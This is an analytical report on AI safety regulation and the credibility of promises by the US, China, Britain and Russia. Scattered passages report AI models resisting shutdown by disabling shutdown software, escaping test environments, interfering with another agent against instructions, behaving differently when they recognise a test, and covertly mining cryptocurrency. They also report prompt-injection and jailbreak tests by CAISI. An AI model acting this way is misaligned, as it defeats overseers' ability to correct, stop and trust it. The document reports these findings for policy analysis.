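Congress has forced the release of more information. On 19 November Brian Mast, a Republican committee chairman, released the list of chip approvals, although it embarrassed a Republican administration. Members of the House are also examining whether Nvidia holdings linked to Lutnick's family influenced his department's decisions. The incoming Democratic majority has promised many more inquiries, including some into how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

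The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has begun an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. An FTC official confirmed this to Reuters on 30 September. The FTC can demand documents that journalists would not see, but it has been less independent of Trump since he dismissed its two Democratic members in March 2025.

Journalists have reported facts that neither the companies nor the agencies announced. The New York Times reported in November that some of the approved Chinese chip buyers had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. The Associated Press learned about CAISI's new reporting line from two former officials, who asked for anonymity because they feared reprisals against current staff.

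A rival that cheated on an agreement with the United States would learn a lot about American compliance from public sources, but less about military and intelligence work. The government itself now reveals less about models because CAISI is silent and the NSA's tests are classified.

### How long an American promise lasts

Trump's position on guardrails changes within weeks. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that in late May 2026 Trump abruptly postponed an order almost identical to the one he signed on 2 June. The signed version offers government testing, but it also includes the words "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Ten days after the signing, his administration suspended Anthropic's models.

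In mid-September, according to Axios, Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he signed the accord, asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" and vowed never to stifle AI. Most of this is consistent if he accepts safety measures as long as they don't slow American companies down. If so, he would be least likely to keep a promise that required a delay, which is the kind that matters most in a race.

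A partner also has to consider what happens after he leaves office in January 2029. The measures differ in how easily someone could undo them:

| Measure | Binding? | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order of 2023 | Yes, for very large training runs | The president, as Trump did in 2025 |
| Order of 2 June 2026 | Not on developers | The president |
| White House accord | No | Any company, by ignoring it |
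| Chip rule of 16 November 2026 | Yes, on chip suppliers and data centres | The administration, or a court |
| State safety laws | Yes | State legislatures, Congress or a court |

American AI policy has reversed more than once. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, sorted countries into tiers that determined how many chips they could buy. Within four months, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. A country that had planned its data centres around the tiers would have had to redo its plans.

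The older record is mixed. The United States left the nuclear deal with Iran, which was not a treaty. But it destroyed its declared stock of chemical weapons, more than 30,000 tons, as an international treaty required. The destruction cost tens of billions of dollars and ended in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's extended deadline. International inspectors could watch it, so this promise was easier to check than most promises about AI would be. Senate approval of the treaty and a law ordering the destruction helped the promise last through five presidents from two parties. No federal promise on AI safety is backed by a Senate-approved treaty or by a law that orders the government to keep it.

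## The record of China

The Chinese government regulates its AI companies more closely than the American government does. Companies in China must test a chatbot and register it with the authorities before releasing it to the public. But most of the required tests concern what AI systems tell people, especially about politics. Chinese work on catastrophic dangers, such as weapons or loss of human control, is almost entirely voluntary, and outsiders can check little of it.

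### Registration before release

China's central rule is the Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. It applies to chatbots, image generators and similar services that could influence public opinion. Companies must assess the safety of these services and register them with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Registration works much like a licence, because officials can test a system and require the company to fix it.

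TC260, a standards committee that works under the CAC's guidance, set out the tests in 2024. Its standard lists 31 risks. The company writes at least 2,000 questions that cover them all, puts at least 1,000 of these to the model, and needs acceptable answers to 90%. The model must also decline at least 95% of a second set of questions, which it should refuse. In a third set, which includes harmless questions about China's political system and history, it may decline no more than 5%, so a company can't pass with a model that avoids all political questions.

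Since September 2025, binding rules have also required companies to put visible labels on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and a hidden mark in the file. Rules on human-like AI, meaning services that imitate a person and form emotional ties with users, took effect on 15 July 2026. They ban virtual partners and family members for minors. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the final version strengthened the protection of children but dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to carry out at scale. Concordia AI, a safety research group in Beijing and Singapore, publishes the newsletter.

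Companies obey these rules even when this delays their products. In 2023 they held back chatbots for months while the CAC finished the Interim Measures, as Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* recounts. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents before the new rules took effect.

Beijing also relaxes rules that would slow its companies too much. An early draft of the 2023 measures would have required all training data to comply with censorship and reflect "core socialist values". The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* estimates that this would have set Chinese developers back by months, because their models had learned from foreign websites full of material that China censors. The final version was milder. Sheehan thinks China has built the world's most detailed AI regulations without dramatically slowing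 innovation. This record is only partly reassuring for a partner in a safety agreement, because Beijing can make companies wait but has not yet made them accept a delay that would lose them their place in the competition.

### Political content and catastrophic risk

Eight of the 31 risks in the test standard concern core socialist values, and they include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and damaging the country's image. The rest concern discrimination, unfair business practices, violations of people's rights and inaccurate answers. None of the 31 is about whether a model could evade its developer's control or help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, so a model could get full marks and still be dangerous in these ways.

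The Interim Measures also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so research and internal use are exempt. The American agent incidents of 2026 all happened during tests or training. The registration system would not have prevented the same accident at a Chinese company, although the accident would break other laws if the agents entered someone else's computers. China added a clause on AI to its Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but AI Safety in China found no new legal requirements in the clause.

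In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies issued a policy on AI agents that names "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Under the policy, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and final decisions are reserved for users. Outlook India calls these provisions rules, while Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks* calls them guidelines. China is also preparing a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, says would be the first in the world.

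### Frameworks and voluntary promises

China's most detailed official document on catastrophic risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 first published in September 2024 and has revised every year. The first version raised the possibility of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power. The second added five grades of risk and the principle of "preventing loss of control".

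TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from testers, or break out of an isolated test and enter real computer systems. It names no companies, though the last case closely resembles the attack on Hugging Face. A new appendix on agents recommends that each agent have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and that a person approve its riskiest actions. It also recommends that the operator cancel the agent's credentials when its work is finished.

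The framework is not binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that the second version could give an early view of future standards and possibly regulations. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has used these annual updates to keep its influence without hurrying to pass more binding rules.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed AI Safety Commitments through an industry alliance in December 2024. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models for dangers, protect data and support research on frontier risks. The commitments do not define a level of danger at which a company must stop.

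Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. Under this voluntary framework, a model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one that crosses a red line should not be developed or deployed further. When the laboratory tested recent models from several countries, none crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people, and the researchers couldn't rule out that most had also crossed it for biological and chemical dangers. These results are old for such a fast-moving field.

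| Measure | Status | Catastrophic risks it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and tests (2023) | Binding | None specifically |
| Content labels (2025) | Binding | None |
| Rules on human-like AI (2026) | Binding | None |
| Policy on agents (May 2026) | Official policy, with a mandatory standard in preparation | Agents out of control |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | Voluntary | Several, including cyberattacks and loss of control |
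| Company commitments (2024) | Voluntary | Frontier risks in general terms |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI framework (2025) | Voluntary | Several, with thresholds for stopping |

Some of the voluntary work may become binding. TC260 recently set up a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. AI Safety in China reports that at the group's first meeting, in March 2026, he asked members to anticipate frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results. But another state-affiliated institute has ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thinks the danger is unlikely in the near term, according to AI Safety in China's summary of its study.

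### Who tests Chinese models

China has no single equivalent of AISI or CAISI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, as China's self-declared counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is a network of existing universities and research institutes that mainly represents China abroad, and it has no power to demand access to a model. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology tests models, and companies can register for its assessments. It added frontier risks to its benchmark in February 2026 (AI Safety in China). State-affiliated testers publish some unwelcome results, such as a finding that most of the coding models they examined lacked sufficient safeguards against cyber misuse.

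The most detailed government reports on Chinese models come from the United States. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one test, the examiners planted malicious instructions to divert an AI agent from its task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on American frontier models. When the examiners used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

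CAISI's superiors had an obvious interest in these results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Commerce Secretary Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. CAISI also counted how often models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives, which has little to do with accidents or weapons. The large gap on jailbreaks is harder to dismiss as propaganda, though the models tested are now old.

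The joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 in July 2026 deserve more weight because Britain has no frontier developer of its own to promote. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and the best American models 28.5. On 41 tasks involving real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

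UK AISI and CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. They had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure those models' full ability, so the experiment could not show whose safeguards were better. In August, researchers said that Kimi K3 had bypassed the restrictions of a test environment at AISI. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters' questions about it.

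Fangcun AI, a Chinese company whose core staff come from Tsinghua University, has since published critical results too. It ran 34 tests on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in October 2026. When warned that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when the model was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. In a long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. The model performed better than earlier DeepSeek models, but it often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in normal use.

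Fangcun took no money or special access from DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. As a safety company, though, it gains if more developers pay for outside assessments. The state-run newspaper Global Times then interviewed Fangcun's staff in *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, where the chief executive said the problems were common to the whole industry. The government evidently tolerates at least some mild public criticism of a leading national company.

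### What developers publish

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine had results available by the time of release, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis did not count general statements that a company had tested a model.

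The 3.6% probably makes the companies look worse than they are. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not extend results for a main model to its other sizes and versions, so a company that tested only the largest of ten versions would get credit for one release out of ten. The companies may also have run private tests. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

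More seriously, it also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests that covered cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. The leading American companies publish much more, including safety frameworks, although the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) faults these for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds and independent audits.

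Chinese companies have recently become more careful. Moonshot began a review after researchers got Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and make biological weapons. By the end of October, Moonshot had restricted Kimi's help with cyberattacks, ByteDance had a new safety department, and Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to headlines in *AI Safety in China*.

Open weights also make up for some of the missing information, because anyone can test the model after its release. But China could restrict this access. In July 2026 its commerce ministry discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to limit foreign downloads of their models' weights (OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*). China introduced new AI export controls in the autumn, though Concordia AI judged in its newsletter that they would not end open-weight releases.

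### The distillation dispute

American companies say that Chinese developers have copied their models by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The American companies object to competitors distilling their models against the terms of service, on a scale that saves much of the cost of original research.

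Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in February 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Its evidence included IP addresses, patterns in the requests and information from other companies. It also said that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a memo to Congress. In April the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mainly Chinese organisations of industrial-scale distillation.

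China's embassy in Washington rejected the White House's charge as unjustified suppression of Chinese companies and said that China protects intellectual property. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on the R1 model in 2025, the company had denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that the underlying model's training data included web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

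Anthropic did not publish the account records, so outsiders cannot check who was behind the accounts. It also used the accusation to argue for tighter chip controls, which would help it against these competitors. Still, the accusation is specific enough that large-scale copying by some Chinese companies seems likely. The case against DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, is the weakest of the three, because by Anthropic's own figures it was responsible for less than 1% of the exchanges.

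The dispute matters for safety because a copied model can acquire dangerous skills without the original's safeguards. It also gives a rival some reason to doubt that these companies would follow a rule they found inconvenient. It is poor evidence about the Chinese government, since nothing published shows that officials ordered the copying. Beijing could improve its standing by investigating the accusations.

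### Safety as a means of holding China back

Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, writes that many people in China see a "strategic intent to contain China's development" behind American talk of AI safety. American policy gives this view some support, since Washington restricts Chinese access to chips in the name of security but refuses to license its own companies' models. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, some Chinese experts ask why the United States should lead the discussion of AI safety when it lacks even a basic federal law.

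China's documents also mix safety with national advantage. The newest version of the governance framework calls innovation the "first priority" and lists export controls by "individual countries" among the safety risks inherent in AI, in the same chapter as faulty chips and poisoned data. A shortage of chips can harm an economy, but it does not make a model more likely to escape control. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports the suspicion that Beijing will use safety talks mainly to complain about export controls.

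China's alternative to rules made in the West is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it first proposed in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The number of signatories later rose to 38, and the agreement came into force on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*. No member of the G7 or the European Union was a founder, as The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* points out.

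The case for WAICO is that most countries have had little say in how the world governs AI. United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) connects the organisation with China's cheap open-weight models, which make China's bid to set rules more attractive to other countries.

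WAICO offers little as a safety body so far. According to Klerk.ru, its tasks are sharing experience and technology, coordinating national strategies, and running joint projects in research, education and industry. They do not include testing models or inspecting developers. At the first summit, Iran's delegates proposed a department for AI ethics and asked for fair access to models and computing power (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*).

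### Accidents, promises and changes of policy

China's AI rules require companies to report some incidents, but the reports go to officials, who don't have to publish them. Chinese researchers do sometimes disclose failures. A technical paper from a team at Alibaba described how an agent in training had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's chips to mine cryptocurrency. The company's firewall detected the activity. Because the team could have left this out, the paper is one of the best signs of openness in the Chinese record.

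Officials behaved differently when an outbreak threatened the government's reputation. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new disease. According to an investigation by the Associated Press, government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before it became public. A team in Shanghai published it on 11 January, and the authorities closed the team's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. China had a legal duty to inform the World Health Organization promptly about such outbreaks. A country that signed an AI agreement with China would have to expect similar delays after a serious accident.

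The closest parallel to an AI safety promise is probably the September 2015 agreement in which Xi Jinping and President Obama renounced hacking to steal commercial secrets. China stood to lose by keeping it, and breaches were hard to prove. The security company FireEye found that intrusions by Chinese groups fell from more than 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. But much of the fall came before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it, which Beijing denied. China may have complied while it feared sanctions and wanted good relations with Washington, then stopped when relations got worse.

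A change of leader threatens Chinese promises less than American ones, because Xi has led the country since 2012 and faces no term limit. But he has few colleagues who could punish him for breaking a promise, which in Weeks's analysis makes a ruler's promises less credible. Policy can also change quickly under the same leader. The government put a general AI law on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025, so the main rules are still regulations that officials can rewrite.

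### Military AI

China's civilian AI rules do not apply to the People's Liberation Army, and China publishes no safety tests of military systems. Outsiders learn about these systems mostly from patents, research papers and procurement notices. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 2,857 AI-related contract awards by the Chinese military in 2023 and 2024. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen military tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek's models. The state arms company Norinco has shown a vehicle that uses DeepSeek and can perform support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Tenders and exhibitions show what the army wants, but not which systems it has in service or how well it controls them.

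In 2018 China said it would support a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on their development. Its definition covers only weapons that learn in ways people do not expect and that nobody can stop once they have started, so a weapon with an off switch would remain legal. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles for responsible use, but China and the United States did not.

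## The records of the United Kingdom and Russia

Neither the United Kingdom nor Russia builds frontier models, so restraining their own companies would do little to support a safety standard. The British government offers other countries its skill at testing AI. The Russian government mainly wants AI that foreigners cannot switch off, and it insists that nobody should write rules for military AI without its consent.

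### Britain's tests

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded AISI in November 2023, and the Labour governments of Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham have kept it. AISI receives roughly $80 million a year, judging by a comparison with CAISI's budget in WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. In the October 2026 budget, the government promised it another £120 million. Professional Security's *Budget comments* also lists £40 million for a separate unit to investigate incidents with rogue AI agents.

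By April 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Since December 2025 it has coordinated a ten-member international network that works on methods of testing AI. The members include the United States, the European Union, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but not China or Russia.

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results for Zero Energy, its hardest cyber test so far. The test simulates the network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, completed it. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in just over five hours. As in AISI's earlier simulation, no human defenders responded,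 and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks.

A test that a model completes can show only a minimum level of ability, and AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Such a test also can't rank the models that pass it. AISI will have to keep building harder tests, which may be difficult at the current pace. AISI took more than four months to build Zero Energy, and in the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* in April, ministers cited its estimate that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months.

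In a letter to Burnham dated 29 November, AISI wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The government published the letter the next day.

Members of Parliament have had more trouble getting answers. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had not confirmed a meeting with his committee for almost two months after the request, and had then proposed a date when members would be away.

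### A tester that cannot demand a model

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute relies on developers' goodwill and that changing this would require legislation. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years later, the government has not introduced such a bill.

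When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister replied that most AI systems should be "regulated at the point of use", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Under this approach, a medical regulator would check an AI system that diagnoses patients, and a financial regulator would check one that approves loans. The approach works less well for frontier models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from a test, before anyone had put them to a use that a British regulator supervises.

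In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after that attack. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she also asked what reporting requirements were in place for such incidents. The main bill Burnham has promised since then, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would make essential services such as hospitals and water companies report serious attacks within 24 hours. As the government describes it, the bill would protect potential victims of AI agents but would not make developers submit models for testing.

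The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* warns that AISI would lose its standing as a trusted technical body if it became a regulator. Companies may show their unreleased models and security flaws more readily to an institute that can't fine them. This is a reasonable argument for keeping AISI weak and giving the power to another body. The Tony Blair Institute also supports a narrow law on frontier AI, with technical details left to a competent authority.

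Such a law would have limited reach. Britain could bar a company from selling an untested model to British customers and put pressure on Google DeepMind in London, but it could not make an American company disobey an order from the US government.

### The models that stayed in America

AISI used to have access to most leading American models before the public did. On 16 June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

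On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a version with relaxed safeguards, only to approved partners. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the model to AISI, although similar American organisations had received it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said that only American organisations had access for now and that it was working with the US government to include foreign partners as quickly as possible.

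AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the loss of access did not yet extend to every developer.

On 22 September Burnham met Trump in New York, where Burnham was promoting AISI as a leader in global AI safety. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an administration official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request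 to Bloomberg the next day.

AISI's earlier access doesn't disprove the official's claim about a standing policy, because American agencies might have tested each of those models first. But the British had evidently not expected to wait. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) had already described fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

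The Telegraph reported on 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, that the White House had dropped the request. The next day, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name all of them, so it is unclear whether AISI received Mythos 5.1. According to NDTV Profit, Narayan had lobbied for the reversal and gave some of the credit to a recent summit with King Charles III. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the change as a softer American stance on international AI safety. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents.

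American officials made the request because they wanted to secure American systems before anyone outside the country could use a model to find their flaws, not because they thought Britain would misuse the models. Trump's June order likewise puts the US government ahead of other trusted partners. On that reasoning, the request would have delayed Britain's access without denying it. But British ministries and hospitals also have flaws to fix, and each day that AISI waits shortens the warning it can give them.

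China has almost no chance of seeing unreleased American models if even an ally in the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, can lose its priority for access to them. Any agreement between Washington and Beijing would have to rely on tests that do not require either side to hand over a model, such as those proposed for a neutral data centre.

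The delay also harmed safety in general, because a second institute can catch what the first one misses. If CAISI and AISI each overlooked a dangerous ability 20% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would overlook it only 4% of the time, so losing one institute would make a failure five times as likely. In practice they share methods and would sometimes make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit. Other countries are also worse off if Britain can't publish its own results, because they would have to rely on the US government's claims about American models.

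AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra show that the institute is working with OpenAI's newest models again. But it regained access through persuasion and has no right to keep it. Narayan told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### The honest broker

Burnham describes Britain as an "honest broker" between other nations on AI. In September he called for a single set of global principles and standards, while Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants the group to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

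1. People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) commits AISI to publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham is also offering AISI's expertise to other countries.

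Britain has begun with Canada, an easier partner. On 13 October 2026, a day after Narayan's announcement, the two countries renewed a partnership that dates from 2024. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will develop compatible standards so that each can recognise the other's security practices. They will also share sensitive information through Five Eyes channels, and their institutes will regularly compare test methods. They will only "explore" exchanging staff and coordinating evaluations. Canada doesn't build frontier models either, so the partnership can improve both countries' tests but cannot replace access to American models.

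Britain has no leading developer to protect, so it has a better claim to impartiality than the United States or China. But AISI depends on American companies for access, which gives it a reason to avoid offending them, and the two sides have close personal ties. In her letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had accepted a lobbying role with Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research.

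Britain also has a commercial interest in standards that require a lot of testing, though such standards might be good for safety too. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the government has estimated that British companies that test and certify AI could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030.

China has its own reasons to doubt British neutrality. Britain belongs to an intelligence alliance with the United States, and in February 2025 both countries refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China signed. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity and did not deal adequately with national security. China can still use British tests if the results are accurate.

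Britain has not always kept its security promises, but it has usually been open about changing them. In 2015 it said it would reduce its nuclear stockpile to no more than 180 warheads by the mid-2020s. In 2021 it raised the limit to 260 and stopped publishing how many warheads it had ready for use. A partner in an AI agreement could expect a British government to say so if it left, but could not assume that Britain would stay as transparent as it is now.

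### Russia's law on sovereign AI

Vladimir Putin signed Russia's first federal AI law in July 2026, and it took effect on 1 September. It covers models with at least one billion parameters, or weights. This is a low limit, since OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020. The law creates two special categories, which the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* explains in detail:

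| | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A Russian developer controls it throughout its life and can fully reproduce it | A Russian developer controls it, including any foreign parts |
| Foreign components | No comparable allowance | Allowed if they have an open licence |
| Location | Russian-owned data centres in Russia | The same |
| Official check | Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" | The same |

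Stricter rules about which models qualify take effect in March 2027. The government can also restrict some state computer systems to sovereign or national models, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to seek the status, even where nothing else requires it.

The law's official purposes include protecting individuals, society and the state, but its known requirements mostly concern control over data and political content. Alexander Shoitov, a deputy minister whose department drafted the law, said in April that AI should have mechanisms to censor both questions and answers. Neither Interfax nor the Atlantic Council describes any duty to test whether a model could carry out cyberattacks, help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control, though later regulations could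 add such a duty.

Russia has researchers who could test the safety of frontier models. The Institute for System Programming, part of the Russian Academy of Sciences, has a centre that develops tools for finding weaknesses in AI software. But no Russian public body is known to publish safety tests of frontier models. The state controls Sber, the largest Russian developer, and could probably force it to follow a standard, but outsiders would have no published results with which to check whether Sber had complied.

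### Sanctions and Chinese chips

Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, attributes Russia's weakness in AI to the war in Ukraine, Western sanctions, the emigration of specialists, weak property rights and courts that can't protect a business from the state. He calls Sber's chatbot, GigaChat, a niche product for the domestic market, particularly the state sector. Nebius, a company set up by a founder of Yandex, won a large contract to supply AI computing power to Microsoft, but it operates from the Netherlands.

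Russia is also short of chips. Its imports of graphics processors and other AI chips in 2024 were 84% below their level before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the Atlantic Council. The figure leaves out some shipments through third countries, so the true fall was probably smaller. In May 2026 Sber said it was looking for Chinese chips to run GigaChat. Chinese developers are short of chips themselves, and the American rule of November 2026 makes it harder for Russian companies to rent chips abroad.

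The provision for national models makes up for some of this, because a Russian company can build on one of the leading open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, without paying for the original training. Russia's independence from Western technology therefore depends partly on Chinese technology, and China could weaken that independence by restricting downloads of new models.

Moscow still hopes to lead a group of countries that want AI from neither American nor Chinese companies. In December 2024 Putin announced an international AI Alliance Network, which would connect AI associations and research institutions in the BRICS countries (which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) and elsewhere. Sber is looking for customers in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. Its first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, admits that its initial systems may be slower and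 less advanced than the best foreign ones, but says that they will cost less and that customers can adapt them.

The alliance is mainly a way to share research and sell Russian technology, and none of its announced purposes is to limit dangerous models. The Atlantic Council also questions how independent the customers would be. The Russian law doesn't guarantee that a foreign government could run its own copy of a model, or that Russian agencies couldn't access its data.

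### Moscow's position on military AI

Russia set out its position on military AI in a working paper for the United Nations in June 2026. It does not object to international talks, provided that they include every state and require consensus for decisions. It wants the UN Disarmament Commission to discuss military AI in general, and a group of government experts on autonomous weapons to continue the detailed work. It opposes a new UN body, partly because the UN is short of money.

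Russia argues that restrictions would be premature until countries agree on what words such as "AI" mean. Humanitarian law already limits how armies may fight, with or without AI. States must also review the legality of new weapons, and they could voluntarily compare how they do so. Russia also holds that AI can make attacks more accurate and so reduce the danger to civilians.

Russia's main complaint is about the summits on "responsible" military AI, such as the one in Spain in February 2026. It asks who would decide whether a state's use of AI was responsible, and by what criteria. It suspects a group of leading countries of writing rules that suit themselves and hold others back. A country that trails in a technology has reason to worry about this. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the principles at the summit in Spain either.

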